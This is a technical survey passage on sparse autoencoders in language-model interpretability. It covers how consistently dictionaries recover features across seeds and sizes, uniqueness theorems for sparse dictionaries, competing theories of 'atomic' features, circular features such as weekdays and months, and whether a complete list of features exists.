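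If k is too large, sparsity is too weak a constraint to identify the true directions. Once k reaches d, the dimension of the space, any d independent directions can reconstruct every vector exactly, provided that activations may be negative, so low error is no reason to prefer the true directions. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) found that, in artificial data with known features, setting k too high or too low reduced both the recovery of the true directions and the agreement between seeds. They suggest choosing the k at which independent runs agree best, because reconstruction error keeps falling as k rises and so can't show when k is too large.

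### Making dictionaries agree

More training data makes dictionaries agree more, up to a point. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, used Paulo and Belrose's matching rule to compare dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For a TopK variant, 2% of the latents matched after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. The dictionaries already reconstructed almost as well as the reference, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that the directions have settled.

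Two of the three pairs of latents that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples have the same position in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely unless both dictionaries started from the same random weights. If they did, dictionaries trained from different seeds would probably agree even less. Training on more data does not entirely remove the disagreement. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, about 8% of the latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens, and that share had levelled off.

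Another remedy is to combine several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from many seeds, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained about as much variance as an ordinary dictionary and had far fewer unstable latents. Fel and colleagues' archetypal autoencoder works within a single run by tying each direction to typical points in the data. They tested it on image models, but Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstructions from it on text.

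Song and colleagues argue that ordinary autoencoders can already be consistent if researchers choose the method and settings well. In their best TopK dictionaries for Pythia 160M, with 16,384 latents, the average cosine between paired latents was 0.80, which doesn't mean that 80% of the latents recur. This figure is also close to a best case, because they picked the settings that gave the highest agreement. Still, about 83% of the pairs had a cosine above 0.58, and a language model rated the similarity of the descriptions in those pairs at 8.3 out of 10 on average. Agreement was weakest for rare latents, with an average cosine of 0.51 for the rarest group and 0.96 for the most frequent. Larger dictionaries mostly add rare latents, which may partly explain why they overlap less.

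Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than a sparsity penalty, while Paulo and Belrose, and separately Gerasimov and colleagues, report the opposite. Song and colleagues averaged over every latent, including many that rarely fired under the penalty and agreed poorly across dictionaries, which may explain some of the conflict. At present, nobody can recommend one method as the most reproducible without specifying the settings and the measure.

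There is a theoretical case for consistency as well. Suppose that two dictionaries rebuild the same vectors exactly with k active latents, and that neither can produce the same vector from two different sets of k activations. With enough suitable vectors, the two must then contain the same directions, up to order and scale. But the number of vectors in the theorem that Song and colleagues use is

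k × (number of ways to choose k latents out of m)²

which is about 10²⁰⁰ for m = 16,384 and k = 32. Real reconstructions are not exact either. The theorem shows that sparsity can determine more directions than there are dimensions, but it gives no assurance about any dictionary that people have trained.

Agreement also depends on whether the dictionary is the right size. Song and colleagues trained dictionaries with 160 latents on artificial data with 80 features. The best-matching latents had an average cosine of 0.95 with the true directions, but agreement between seeds was only 0.77, because each run used the spare latents differently. With 80 latents for 800 features, the average cosine was 0.75 and agreement between seeds was 0.60. When groups of features differed in frequency, a group that appeared twice as often received about 2.6 times as many latents. The same dictionary can therefore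 have too many latents for common features and too few for rare ones, and changing m would not correct both.

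## The case for a fixed set of features

A model could have a fixed set of features even if its dictionaries disagree. Each dictionary could contain some of the true features along with errors that vary from run to run, as the oversized dictionaries did on Song and colleagues' artificial data.

Research on images gave an early reason to expect fixed features. Sparse dictionaries for small patches of photographs tend to consist of short stripes at various positions and angles, and researchers have obtained similar stripes with different algorithms and photographs. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, cite this regularity as a reason to ask when sparse data have only one possible dictionary.

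### When sparse data have only one dictionary

*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) shows that data without noise can determine a unique set of directions. Suppose every vector is an exact sum of at most k of m directions. Under two conditions, any other dictionary of m directions that rebuilds every vector from at most k of them must contain the same directions, up to order and scale, regardless of which algorithm produced it.

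The first condition, called the spark condition, is that two different sets of activations, each with at most k features active, never give the same vector. In the diet headline example, the three topics at 120 degrees to each other fail this condition for k = 2 if activations can be negative. When m is at least 2k, the condition requires at least 2k dimensions, and with that many, almost any choice of directions satisfies it.

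The second condition is that the inputs are varied enough. When k = 1, one input per direction is sufficient. Each vector then lies along a single direction of the other dictionary, and no two vectors share a direction because, under the spark condition, no two vectors are parallel.

With k = 2, each headline uses a pair of latents. Suppose that tennis, cooking and banking are perpendicular directions in three dimensions, and that four headlines combine tennis and cooking in different proportions. A rival dictionary with three latents has only three possible pairs, so at least two of the four headlines must use the same pair. Those two headlines determine the tennis-cooking plane, so the pair must span it. Likewise, if four other headlines combine tennis and banking in different proportions, another pair must span the tennis-banking plane. The two pairs share one latent, which therefore lies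 in both planes. The planes meet only along the tennis direction, so this latent must point along tennis.

Twelve headlines, four for each pair of topics, therefore determine all three directions. The general formula in Garfinkle and Hillar is

m × [(k − 1) × (number of ways to choose k latents out of m) + 1]

which is about 10¹⁰⁵ inputs for m = 16,384 and k = 32. This is far fewer than the 10²⁰⁰ in the version that Song and colleagues use, and still impossibly many. Hillar and Sommer show that about 10¹⁰¹ would do if activations are random and the inputs cover every combination of k features. These numbers are sufficient but perhaps not necessary, so real data might determine a dictionary with far fewer inputs.

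But the inputs need not cover every combination. Garfinkle and Hillar require only that, for each feature, some set of combinations has that feature and no other in common. For example, arrange 100 features in a ten-by-ten grid, and let each input activate features from a single row or a single column. These 20 combinations are enough, because each feature is the only one in both its row and its column.

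The theorem also allows for noise and for dictionaries that are too large. If the reconstruction errors are small enough, the errors in the recovered directions are at most proportional to them. In the grid example, a dictionary with 110 latents must still contain at least 90 of the 100 true directions. This guaranteed number falls as the dictionary grows and reaches zero at 200 latents. Any such guarantee must limit the dictionary's size, because a dictionary with one latent for every input always gives zero error.

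### The postulate of atomic features

The theorems so far give both dictionaries the same limit on active latents. Peng and colleagues ask what happens when this limit and the size of the dictionary can both vary. They start from a postulate, a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis, and call the features in it atoms. It has three parts:

- Every vector f(x) is exactly the sum of its active atoms' directions, each multiplied by its activation.
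- At most K of the M atoms are active on any input, and activations are never negative. (K refers to the atoms here, and k to the limit that an experimenter sets for a dictionary.)
- For any list v of activations with at most 2K nonzero entries, the vector it produces is at least γ times as long as v, where γ is a fixed positive number.

The last part is a stronger version of the spark condition. Two descriptions that each use at most K atoms differ in at most 2K entries, so different descriptions always give vectors some distance apart.

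If the inputs are rich enough, the postulate makes the atoms unique in a broad sense. Suppose a dictionary rebuilds every vector exactly and keeps its own descriptions apart in the same way. Then it needs at least K active latents on some input. If it has M latents and at most K are ever active at once, it is the atomic dictionary. If it has fewer than M latents, it needs at least 2K active latents on some input.

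Leask and colleagues' example of colours and shapes does not contradict this, because it lacks richness. All blue squares in it have the same vector, so one latent can represent them, and nine latents with one active at a time represent the data as well as six with two active. With richness, the strengths of blue and square can vary separately, so the vectors of blue squares spread over part of a plane. No finite set of directions, used one at a time, can reconstruct all of those vectors exactly.

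Richness is a strong assumption because it requires inputs that use every combination of K atoms. If a text about labradors is always about dogs too, no input combines "labrador" with K − 1 atoms that don't include "dog", so the uniqueness theorem doesn't apply.

A further theorem shows how costly it would be to leave atoms out. For almost every arrangement of the M directions, an exact dictionary with m latents, where m is larger than d, must on some input use at least

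1 + (d − 1)(M − m)/M

of them. In a space with 3,072 dimensions, a dictionary with 10% fewer latents than there are atoms would need more than 300 active latents. Any exact dictionary that keeps its descriptions apart must also have more than M/2 latents, so one with a million latents would prove that M is below two million. Real dictionaries leave errors, however, and their error curves show no sudden improvement at a particular size.

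### What a dictionary that is too small contains

The result Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle covers dictionaries that have fewer than M latents and rebuild vectors only approximately. As a dictionary grows, it should recover more of the atoms, starting with the most common. Features in a small dictionary would then be real, and larger dictionaries would keep them.

Their example is a person with a very limited vocabulary who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day. The word "sidewalktree" would describe this scene in one word instead of two. But describing a tree on its own would then take two words, such as "nosidewalk sidewalktree", where "tree" would have been enough. If activations can't be negative, these two invented words can't describe a sidewalk without a tree. The ordinary words are therefore the better choice if both things sometimes appear alone.

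The theorem applies when exactly K atoms are active on every training input. Whenever one atom is active, each of the others must be inactive at least a fixed share of the time. Activations must also vary over their whole range. The dictionary must allow exactly K active latents, and its error must be within a constant factor of the lowest possible for its size.

Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, with the atoms in order from most to least common. The tail mass T(m) is the sum of these shares over all atoms after the first m, which is the average number of active atoms per input that a dictionary of the m most common atoms would miss. A dictionary of size m recovers every atom for which

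pᵢ ≥ C T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. The comparison makes sense because a dictionary of the m most common atoms has an error of at most about K times T(m). A dictionary that does nearly as well can't leave out an atom that would add much more error than this by itself.

The number of atoms the formula covers depends on how quickly their frequencies fall. Suppose that C is 1, M is very large and the dictionary has 131,072 latents. If frequencies are proportional to 1/i², the formula guarantees about 360 atoms. If they are proportional to 1/i^1.5, it guarantees about 30. If they are proportional to 1/i (Zipf's law), it guarantees none unless the number of latents is more than a third of the number of atoms.

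The constant in the published proof is also much larger than 1. For K = 32 it exceeds 10³⁰⁰⁰ even if every other quantity in it takes its most favourable value, so the proof guarantees nothing for any dictionary of realistic size. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is weak, but report that autoencoders recovered a much larger share of the atoms in simulations. Korznikov and colleagues' results on artificial data also fit the predicted order, since most of their autoencoders recovered few directions, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The theorem therefore makes the recovery principle plausible, but the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

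### Do directions persist as dictionaries grow?

Peng and colleagues tested the principle on two text-embedding models, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 (3,072 dimensions) and Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B (4,096 dimensions). They embedded about 90 million questions, answers and passages with each model and trained TopK autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents. They raised k with dictionary size, from 32 in the smaller dictionaries to 64 and then 128 in the largest two.

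Their first prediction is that many directions in a small dictionary have a match in every larger one. They paired directions one to one, counted a pair as a match if its cosine was at least 0.7, and called a direction persistent if it had a match in all the larger dictionaries. The "k = 128" column below gives the results after they retrained only the smaller dictionary with k = 128. The last column compares two dictionaries of the same size that differ only in their seeds.

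| Model | Latents (m) | Persistent, original k | Persistent, k = 128 | Matched with a new seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 512 | 59% | 43% | 92% |
| Gemini | 4,096 | 73% | 59% | 87% |
| Gemini | 32,768 | 48% | 39% | 54% |
| Nemotron | 512 | 51% | 41% | not tested |
| Nemotron | 4,096 | 69% | 64% | not tested |
| Nemotron | 32,768 | 39% | 42% | not tested |

Random directions in thousands of dimensions would almost never match, so these results are strong evidence against the view that larger dictionaries replace the features of smaller ones. Comparing dictionaries trained from different seeds strengthens that evidence. At 4,096 latents, 13% of the Gemini directions have no match in a dictionary of the same size trained from another seed, so the 73% match rate across sizes is not far below the highest one could expect. At 32,768 latents, nearly half of the directions have no match when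 only the seed changes, and only slightly more have none in the two larger dictionaries, so most of the instability there has little to do with size.

The choice of k matters at least as much as the seed. In the Gemini dictionary with 4,096 latents, changing k from 32 to 128 left 28% of the directions without a match in a dictionary of the same size. The lower persistence with k = 128 is hard to interpret, though, because most of the larger dictionaries in that comparison had k = 64.

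More common latents are more likely to persist, as the theory requires. In the 65,536-latent dictionaries, a randomly chosen persistent latent is more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one about 82% of the time for Gemini and 92% for Nemotron. But rare latents have fewer examples to learn from, so they should vary more between dictionaries whether or not the model has atoms.

The 0.7 threshold is also loose. Two directions with that cosine similarity are about 45 degrees apart, and their latents can activate on quite different inputs. When Peng and colleagues instead matched latents by the correlation between their activations, 60% of the Gemini latents and 66% of the Nemotron latents at size 4,096 were persistent. These figures are more relevant to whether a feature keeps its meaning.

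The results show that a model can have many more reproducible directions than dimensions. At 32,768 latents, depending on k, about 12,900 to 15,900 Gemini directions were persistent, four to five times the dimension of the space. But this count gives no estimate of M, because it does not level off as the number of latents grows. With the original settings, it is 303 at 512 latents, 2,974 at 4,096 and 15,881 at 32,768.

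### Do different texts give the same directions?

The second prediction is that dictionaries trained on different texts share the atoms that are common in both texts. Peng and colleagues split twelve of their thirteen datasets into those built from Wikipedia and the rest, and separately into two random groups. They trained a dictionary with 16,384 latents on each of the four collections, then compared the dictionaries with each other and with one trained on everything.

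Between 26% and 59% of the directions matched, depending on the pair. For principal components, at most 15% matched, and typically about 1%. When compared by their activations, between 22% and 61% of the latents matched. Some overlap is unsurprising because the full collection contains the texts of the other four, but even the lowest share of matching directions, 26%, is far above chance.

Principal components are a weak baseline, because small differences in the data can rotate components with similar variances. The comparison does show that not every method applied to these embeddings finds the same directions across collections. But the shared directions might not be atoms, since cluster centres might also recur.

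The agreement could also come from the texts rather than the models. Heap and colleagues found that even untrained networks preserve directions for words, and such directions might also persist across dictionary sizes and collections. The same doubt applies to the comparison between the two embedding models. About 11,000 latents in the largest Gemini dictionary have a partner in the largest Nemotron dictionary with an activation correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 have one with a correlation of at least 0.5. Peng and colleagues suggest that different models may share a single set of atoms, but shared subject matter in the texts could produce many of the same matches.

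### When general features disappear and return

In earlier experiments, general features, which are active whenever a more specific one is, split as dictionaries grew. The third prediction is that the general feature should eventually return alongside the specific ones if the recovery principle also holds for hierarchies. Peng and colleagues prove a version of this prediction for groups of one general atom and two specific ones.

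The version guarantees only that some latent fires on the right inputs, not that its direction is right. Let the dog atom have direction a and activation z, and the labrador atom direction b and activation w. For any positive number λ,

za + wb = (z + λw)a + w(b − λa)

Both sides give the same vector with the same atoms active. The labrador direction could therefore be b or b − λa, and we could not distinguish the two from any data as long as every labrador text is also a dog text. Even if a model had atoms, their directions would not always be unique.

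To test the prediction, Peng and colleagues used three hierarchies with known answers: the first letter and first two letters of words, the continents and countries of cities, and biological groups from kingdoms to genera. For each category, they chose the latent and threshold that best identified its members in half the data, then scored that pair on the other half. The score is 1 if the latent fires on all members and nothing else. At every level of the three hierarchies, the average score was highest for dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. A larger dictionary offers more latents to choose from, which probably accounts for some of the improvement. For cities, the researchers had to embed questions such as "what continent is Paris in", because no dictionary reliably identified the continent from the name alone.

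A general feature for words that begin with "a" disappears and returns. For each beginning, the table gives the share of words on which the general "a" latent fires in three Gemini dictionaries.

| Latents (m) | k | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, most of those words activate separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" instead of the general latent. At 131,072, the general latent fires on nearly all of them again, and each beginning also has its own latent.

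The rows of the table also differ in k, and this seems to explain the gap in the middle. When the researchers gave the smaller dictionaries the same k as the largest ones, the general feature no longer disappeared. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active latents. The return of the "a" latent is therefore not good evidence for an effect of size.

Dorrell's theory, which assumes a penalty on total activation, seems to rule out a separate general latent. The autoencoders of Peng and colleagues have no such penalty, only a fixed limit on the number of active latents, so a separate general latent does not increase the loss once that limit is high enough.

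### Latents as molecules

Peng and colleagues call a learned direction a "molecule" if it is a weighted sum of several atoms. For example, one latent in the Gemini dictionary with 4,096 latents fires on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The dictionary with 131,072 latents has a separate latent for each.

The same idea can explain splitting. Suppose that pet, dog and cat are atoms with perpendicular directions, and that all activations are 1. Half of the texts about pets are about dogs and half are about cats. If the dictionary has one latent for these texts, its best direction is twice the pet direction plus the dog and cat directions, scaled to length one. This latent fires on every text in the group, so it looks like a pet feature. With two latents, the best directions are pet plus dog and pet plus cat, and neither latent fires on the whole group.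 With three, the dictionary can have one latent for each atom.

In this example, however, the two combined latents rebuild every text exactly, using one active latent per text. A third would reduce the error only if the strengths of pet and dog varied separately, or if some texts about pets involved neither dogs nor cats. The hierarchical theorem assumes that strengths vary separately. In real embeddings, this may be true of some hierarchies but not others.

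Molecules also show why matching latents by direction can mislead. In the dictionary with 2,048 latents, the direction of the general "a" latent is about 0.92 times that of the "a" latent in the largest dictionary, plus small amounts of other latents' directions. With a threshold of 0.7, the two count as a match, even though the smaller dictionary's latent misses about three quarters of the words that begin with "ab". The persistence figures based on directions therefore include features that have split.

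The analysis uses the latents of the largest dictionary as stand-ins for atoms, so it can't test whether they are atoms. The angles between the latents' directions are better evidence. If latents for related things are molecules with a common part, their directions should overlap, and the overlap should fall as the molecules separate. For latents that identify words by their first letters, the median cosine between pairs fell from 0.144 in a dictionary of 32,768 latents to 0.008 in one of 131,072, although k also doubled.

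In Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries, the latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, Alcatraz and other places in San Francisco have similar directions, which this account attributes to a shared atom for the area. Peng and colleagues infer that the sparsity penalty in those dictionaries was too high. But directions can be similar without being molecules, as the word clusters in Prieto and colleagues' network show.

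### A rival definition of atoms

The uniqueness theorem applies only to atoms as the postulate defines them. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, use a different definition, which requires atoms to be nearly perpendicular. They measure angles after a linear transformation of the space, because a model's outputs don't determine the ordinary angles between its vectors. Before the transformation, the angles between the vectors of unrelated names tend to differ clearly from 90 degrees. Afterward, they average close to 90, which Hu and colleagues take as a sign that they have found the space's true geometry.

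This result is weak evidence, because the transformation produces it for almost any vectors. The transformation is a form of whitening that doesn't first subtract the average. Afterward, the squared length of a vector in d dimensions averages d, while the inner product of two independently chosen vectors averages at most 1, so angles are near 90 degrees whether or not the space has atoms.

Hu and colleagues then score a proposed set of atoms on two criteria. Faithfulness is the share of variance that the set explains. Stability compares the overlap between directions, μ, with the number active at once, K. If

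μ < 1/(2K − 1)

then no two combinations of at most K directions give the same vector. The stability score is the largest share of the data for which this holds, using quantiles of overlap and sparsity instead of their maximums. It has nothing to do with whether a second training run finds the same directions.

The latents of existing sparse autoencoders averaged 49% for faithfulness and 68% for stability on activations for about 20,000 names of people, places and other subjects. New autoencoders with learned thresholds averaged above 99% on both measures across the layers of each of three language models.

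A dictionary with one latent for every input would also pass both tests. It rebuilds every vector exactly, and with K = 1 the stability condition only requires overlaps below 1, which holds whenever no two inputs point in the same direction. The new autoencoders may be close to this trivial case. In an experiment on Gemma 2 2B, Hu and colleagues varied the number of latents in steps of 9,216 and found that faithfulness was high only when the dictionary was large enough for the amount of data. They then chose a size of "4×" for the 20,000 names. In units of 9,216, that is 36,864 latents, more than one per name.

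They also offer a theorem on identifiability, but it is weaker than the uniqueness theorems. It shows that an autoencoder whose weights already contain the atoms will rebuild every vector exactly if the overlaps are small enough and no active atom is too weak. It doesn't show that training would find those weights, or that no other set of directions could do equally well.

The two theories also imply different counts. Peng and colleagues treat M as a property of the model, and more varied text only changes which atoms a dictionary finds first. Hu and colleagues write that the scale of the data determines the scale of the atoms, so a larger collection of names would give a larger count for the same model.

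## When one feature is not one direction

Both theories of atoms give each feature a single direction, as the linear representation hypothesis does. This suits a property that an input has to some degree, such as how much a headline is about tennis. It doesn't suit the time of year, because December comes just before January, and a straight line would put them at opposite ends. A circle can put them next to each other, but it needs two dimensions. To count the features in that plane, we first have to decide whether to count the whole circle, each of its two dimensions, or each month as one feature.

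### What makes a circle one feature

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) allows a feature to have several dimensions. A feature's activation is then a short list of numbers instead of a single number, and the vector f(x) is still a sum over the active features.

Without a further condition, any group of ordinary features would count as one large feature, so Engels and colleagues require a feature to be irreducible. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. Their examples are latitude and longitude, which could be independent, and dog breeds, which exclude one another.

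A continuous circle is irreducible. If x² + y² = 1, knowing x leaves at most two possible values for y, so the coordinates are not independent, and rotating the circle doesn't change this. A straight line also meets the circle in at most two points, so no sizeable part of the data lies on a line. Real data are never this exact, so Engels and colleagues use two indices to measure how dependent the coordinates are and how much of the data lies near a line. The first is the information one coordinate gives about the other, minimized over all rotations. The second is the largest share of points that fits into a narrow band around a line.

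They searched for such features with sparse autoencoders. A dictionary is likely to use many latents with similar directions for one multi-dimensional feature, so they grouped the latents of a GPT-2 small dictionary into 1,000 clusters by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time, and plotted the results. Three clusters showed the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle. These clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a score that combines the two indices. Mistral AI's language model Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

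The clustering used no labels, but the researchers recognised the circles by eye. They don't know why they found so few other interpretable multi-dimensional features. Their method may miss some, most may have more than two dimensions, or there may not be many. Shi and colleagues also conclude that the known examples don't show how common such features are.

### Whether models use the circles

To find out whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues gave them questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it did about as well as guessing.

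The researchers then edited the activations at the word for the day. To change Monday to Friday, for example, they moved the vector's position in the plane to Friday's point on the circle and set everything outside the plane to its average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector. At other points in the plane, the answer depended mainly on the angle. The plane from the clustered latents worked nearly as well as one fitted directly to labelled activations. At layer 8 of Mistral, the average effect on the model's output scores was 2.01 with the plane from the latents and 2.58 with the fitted plane.

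These edits are good evidence that the model uses the plane to identify the day, but they don't show that it adds days by rotating around the circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B adds differently. The model has a circle of months at the word "August", but not at layer 18 of the last token, where it combines the month with the number. To find the month six months after August, it seems to add six and eight there to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February.

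Feucht and colleagues tested this by copying part of the activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, which made the model answer "February". Copying from month questions into addition problems made it output the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. The sums lie on circles that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps rather than every 7 or 12. So this model calculates with multi-dimensional features, but not with the calendar circles.

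### Covering a circle with directions

A dictionary contains only directions, so it needs several latents to represent a circle. Suppose each point is represented by only one latent, whose direction must have a cosine of at least c with the point. Each direction then covers an arc of 2 arccos(c), so the circle needs 360 degrees divided by this arc, rounded up, directions. For c = 0.95, each direction covers 36.4 degrees, and 360/36.4 is about 9.9, so the circle needs 10 directions.

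| Lowest cosine allowed | Arc covered by each direction | Directions for a circle | Directions for a sphere, at least | Largest squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 91.1° | 4 | 7 | 0.51 |
| 0.95 | 36.4° | 10 | 40 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 16.2° | 23 | 200 | 0.02 |

The same circle therefore yields 4, 10 or 23 latents, and the number grows without limit as the tolerance shrinks. It grows faster for surfaces with more dimensions. The values in the sphere column are the sphere's area divided by the area that one direction covers. The true numbers are higher because round patches must overlap to leave no gaps.

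If two latents can be active at once, three directions spaced 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every point on the circle exactly, without negative activations. A penalty on total activation still favours using more directions. For a unit-length point halfway between two neighbouring directions, the total activation is 2 with three evenly spaced directions, 1.41 with four, 1.05 with ten and 1.01 with 23. Each additional latent reduces this total by less than the one before.

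Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) saw this in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* when they trained autoencoders with such a penalty on points from a circle. The loss kept falling until dozens of latents covered the circle, each firing on a short arc.

### Common surfaces and rare features

Latents that cover a circle more finely are not available for other features. Michaud and colleagues model this as a problem of allocation. Feature i is active on a share pᵢ of inputs and receives nᵢ of the m latents, and L(nᵢ) is the loss that remains when it is active. Training minimises

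p1 L(n1) + p2 L(n2) + p3 L(n3) + ...

If every feature has one direction and a fixed strength, a second latent for the same feature does not reduce the loss. The best dictionary of m latents then has one for each of the m most common features. But if a feature lies on a surface, each extra latent lowers its loss slightly. If that feature is common enough, its thousandth latent can reduce the total loss more than the first latent for a rare feature.

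The outcome depends on two rates. Suppose that pᵢ is proportional to 1/i^(1+α), so a larger α means that features become rare more quickly. Suppose also that L(n) is 1/n^β for every feature, so a small β means that extra latents keep helping for a long time. The best allocation gives each feature a number of latents proportional to

1 / i^((1+α)/(1+β))

If β is smaller than α, the exponent is greater than 1 and the sum of these terms over all features is finite. The most common feature then keeps a fixed share of the latents, however large the dictionary is. The number of features that receive any latents grows only as m^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, ten times as many latents would represent only five times as many features. If β is larger than α, this number grows in proportion to m.

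A single surface can cause the problem. In one simulation, Michaud and colleagues made only the most common feature a surface, set α to 0.5 and made β much smaller. A dictionary of 100 million latents then represented only 3 million features, so about 97 million latents went to that surface.

Michaud and colleagues could not determine whether real dictionaries behave like this, because nobody knows α or β for a trained model. For hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, they measured a β of about 0.05. For α, they suggest 0.5 to 0.7, based on how often latents fire in two dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. This estimate appears to contain an error. The firing frequencies fall roughly as 1/i^0.57 and 1/i^0.74, but the exponent in their scaling model is 1 + α, so α would be negative and surfaces could not take most of the latents. As they acknowledge, latent frequencies are a poor guide to feature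 frequencies anyway, because of absorption and because several latents may share a surface.

The best reason to doubt the problem is that real features vary in strength. The circles in GPT-2 are closer to cones, since the distance from the centre also varies. When Michaud and colleagues let the points in their artificial data vary in length between 0.5 and 2, adding latents stopped reducing the loss at about two per dimension, one for each end of each axis. A likely explanation is that a latent fires when a projection exceeds a fixed threshold, which picks out a wider arc for long vectors than for short ones.

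They also looked for signs of crowded latents in the Gemma dictionaries. If thousands of latents covered one low-dimensional surface, each should have a neighbour pointing in almost the same direction, but few did. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents with a neighbour at a cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the one they examined more closely, all of these neighbours were dead.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) describe two clean ways for a sparse autoencoder to represent a surface. A small group of latents can span the whole surface and fire together everywhere on it, or each latent can cover its own region. They found that trained autoencoders mix the two, with many redundant latents. They therefore propose treating the surface as the unit of analysis and look for groups of latents that tend to fire on the same inputs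 or on different ones.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this also helps explain why dictionaries with different seeds disagree, because there are many equally good ways to divide a surface. But circles alone can't explain much of the disagreement. With four or more evenly spaced directions, any other direction in the plane is within 45 degrees of one of them. That gives a cosine of at least 0.707, which would count as a match at the usual threshold of 0.7. Higher-dimensional surfaces could produce mismatches.

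### Seven days or one circle

Ordinary features can also form a circle if they occur together in the right pattern. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) shows this with a model of seasonal words. Word i has a centre tᵢ somewhere in the year and is most common around that time:

P(i | t) = P(i) (1 + g(t − tᵢ))

where g is a function with a peak at zero. Averaged over the year, the ratio P(i, j)/(P(i)P(j)) depends only on how far apart the two words' centres are. If the centres are evenly spaced, each row of the co-occurrence table is a shifted copy of the row before. The principal components of such a table are waves, and the two slowest, a sine and a cosine with a period of one year, place the words on a circle. Prieto and colleagues found a circle of months in their network too, although each month was a separate yes-or-no feature by construction.

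Looking for meaningful points between neighbouring features can help distinguish a continuous circle from a ring of separate features. Engels and colleagues reported that "very early on Monday" moves Mistral's vector towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moves it towards Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found similar shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but stating a clock time moved the vector by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases like "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size.

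The model also did not seem to use these shifts to predict the time of day. Gupta and colleagues moved the vector for Wednesday halfway to the next day in sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and the predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. A move of the same size outside the circle, along the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours.

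Sentences that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", did not fill the gaps either. Their vectors stayed close to the line from the centre to one of the two days, which Gupta and colleagues call a spoke. The vectors were 21% to 27% closer to the centre when both days were equally likely than when one was certain. When the researchers moved an early-layer vector around the circle at constant speed, the model's output changed slowly near each day and quickly in between.

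An ordinary linear feature whose strength varies should produce a spoke. The weekdays could therefore be seven such features in one plane, with a cosine of about 0.62 between neighbours if they are evenly spaced. They would then fail the strict test of irreducibility, because a line along one spoke would contain all the points for that day and none for the others. The same plane can be counted as one circle, two dimensions or seven directions.

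Gupta and colleagues caution that their result may not extend to colour or temperature, because weekdays are discrete to begin with. Smooth changes in a model's output are weak evidence that a feature is continuous. Bhalla and colleagues report such changes when they move a vector between colours or between temperatures, but they report the same for weekdays. Gupta and colleagues also found that edits close to the output look smooth even when edits in early layers produce steps. If temperature is continuous, the number of directions it needs will depend on the tolerance, as it does for the circle.

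### Whether there is a complete list

The disagreement over weekdays is about what belongs on the list of features. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, questions whether a complete list exists. He distinguishes a weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which some or many of the features a network uses have directions, from a strong version, in which all or nearly all of them do. He considers the weak version well supported, but points out that finding many directions doesn't show that a network uses nothing else.

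His main argument, which comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can act on knowledge without storing it explicitly. A chess player probably has some internal picture of the board. But if the player also stored the rule for moving a knight, something would still have to apply that rule, so at some point a mechanism must behave correctly without following a stored rule. The chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because of a long search through possible continuations. It stores the preference but may not store the reasons anywhere.

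If a model can name a London borough without having a direction for it, the lack of a latent for that borough is not evidence of a missing feature. This would weaken the argument that Claude 3 Sonnet must have more features than its dictionaries contain because it can name boroughs that have no latent. Smith also doubts that the world divides into simple concepts, since "dog" and "greyhound" seem equally good candidates. Some variables, like the counter in a program's loop, make sense only as part of a calculation, so nobody could identify them from the texts on which they are active.

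The best reply comes from a commenter on Smith's essay, who argues that directions should appear wherever a layer both combines properties and makes decisions about them. Properties are easier to combine if each has its own subspace, and a decision boundary has a direction perpendicular to it. Each neuron in the next layer also begins by projecting the vector onto a direction, so any property it uses must change the vector along some direction. AlphaZero's search is less relevant because it runs outside the neural network, while a language model computes each token in a fixed number of layers.

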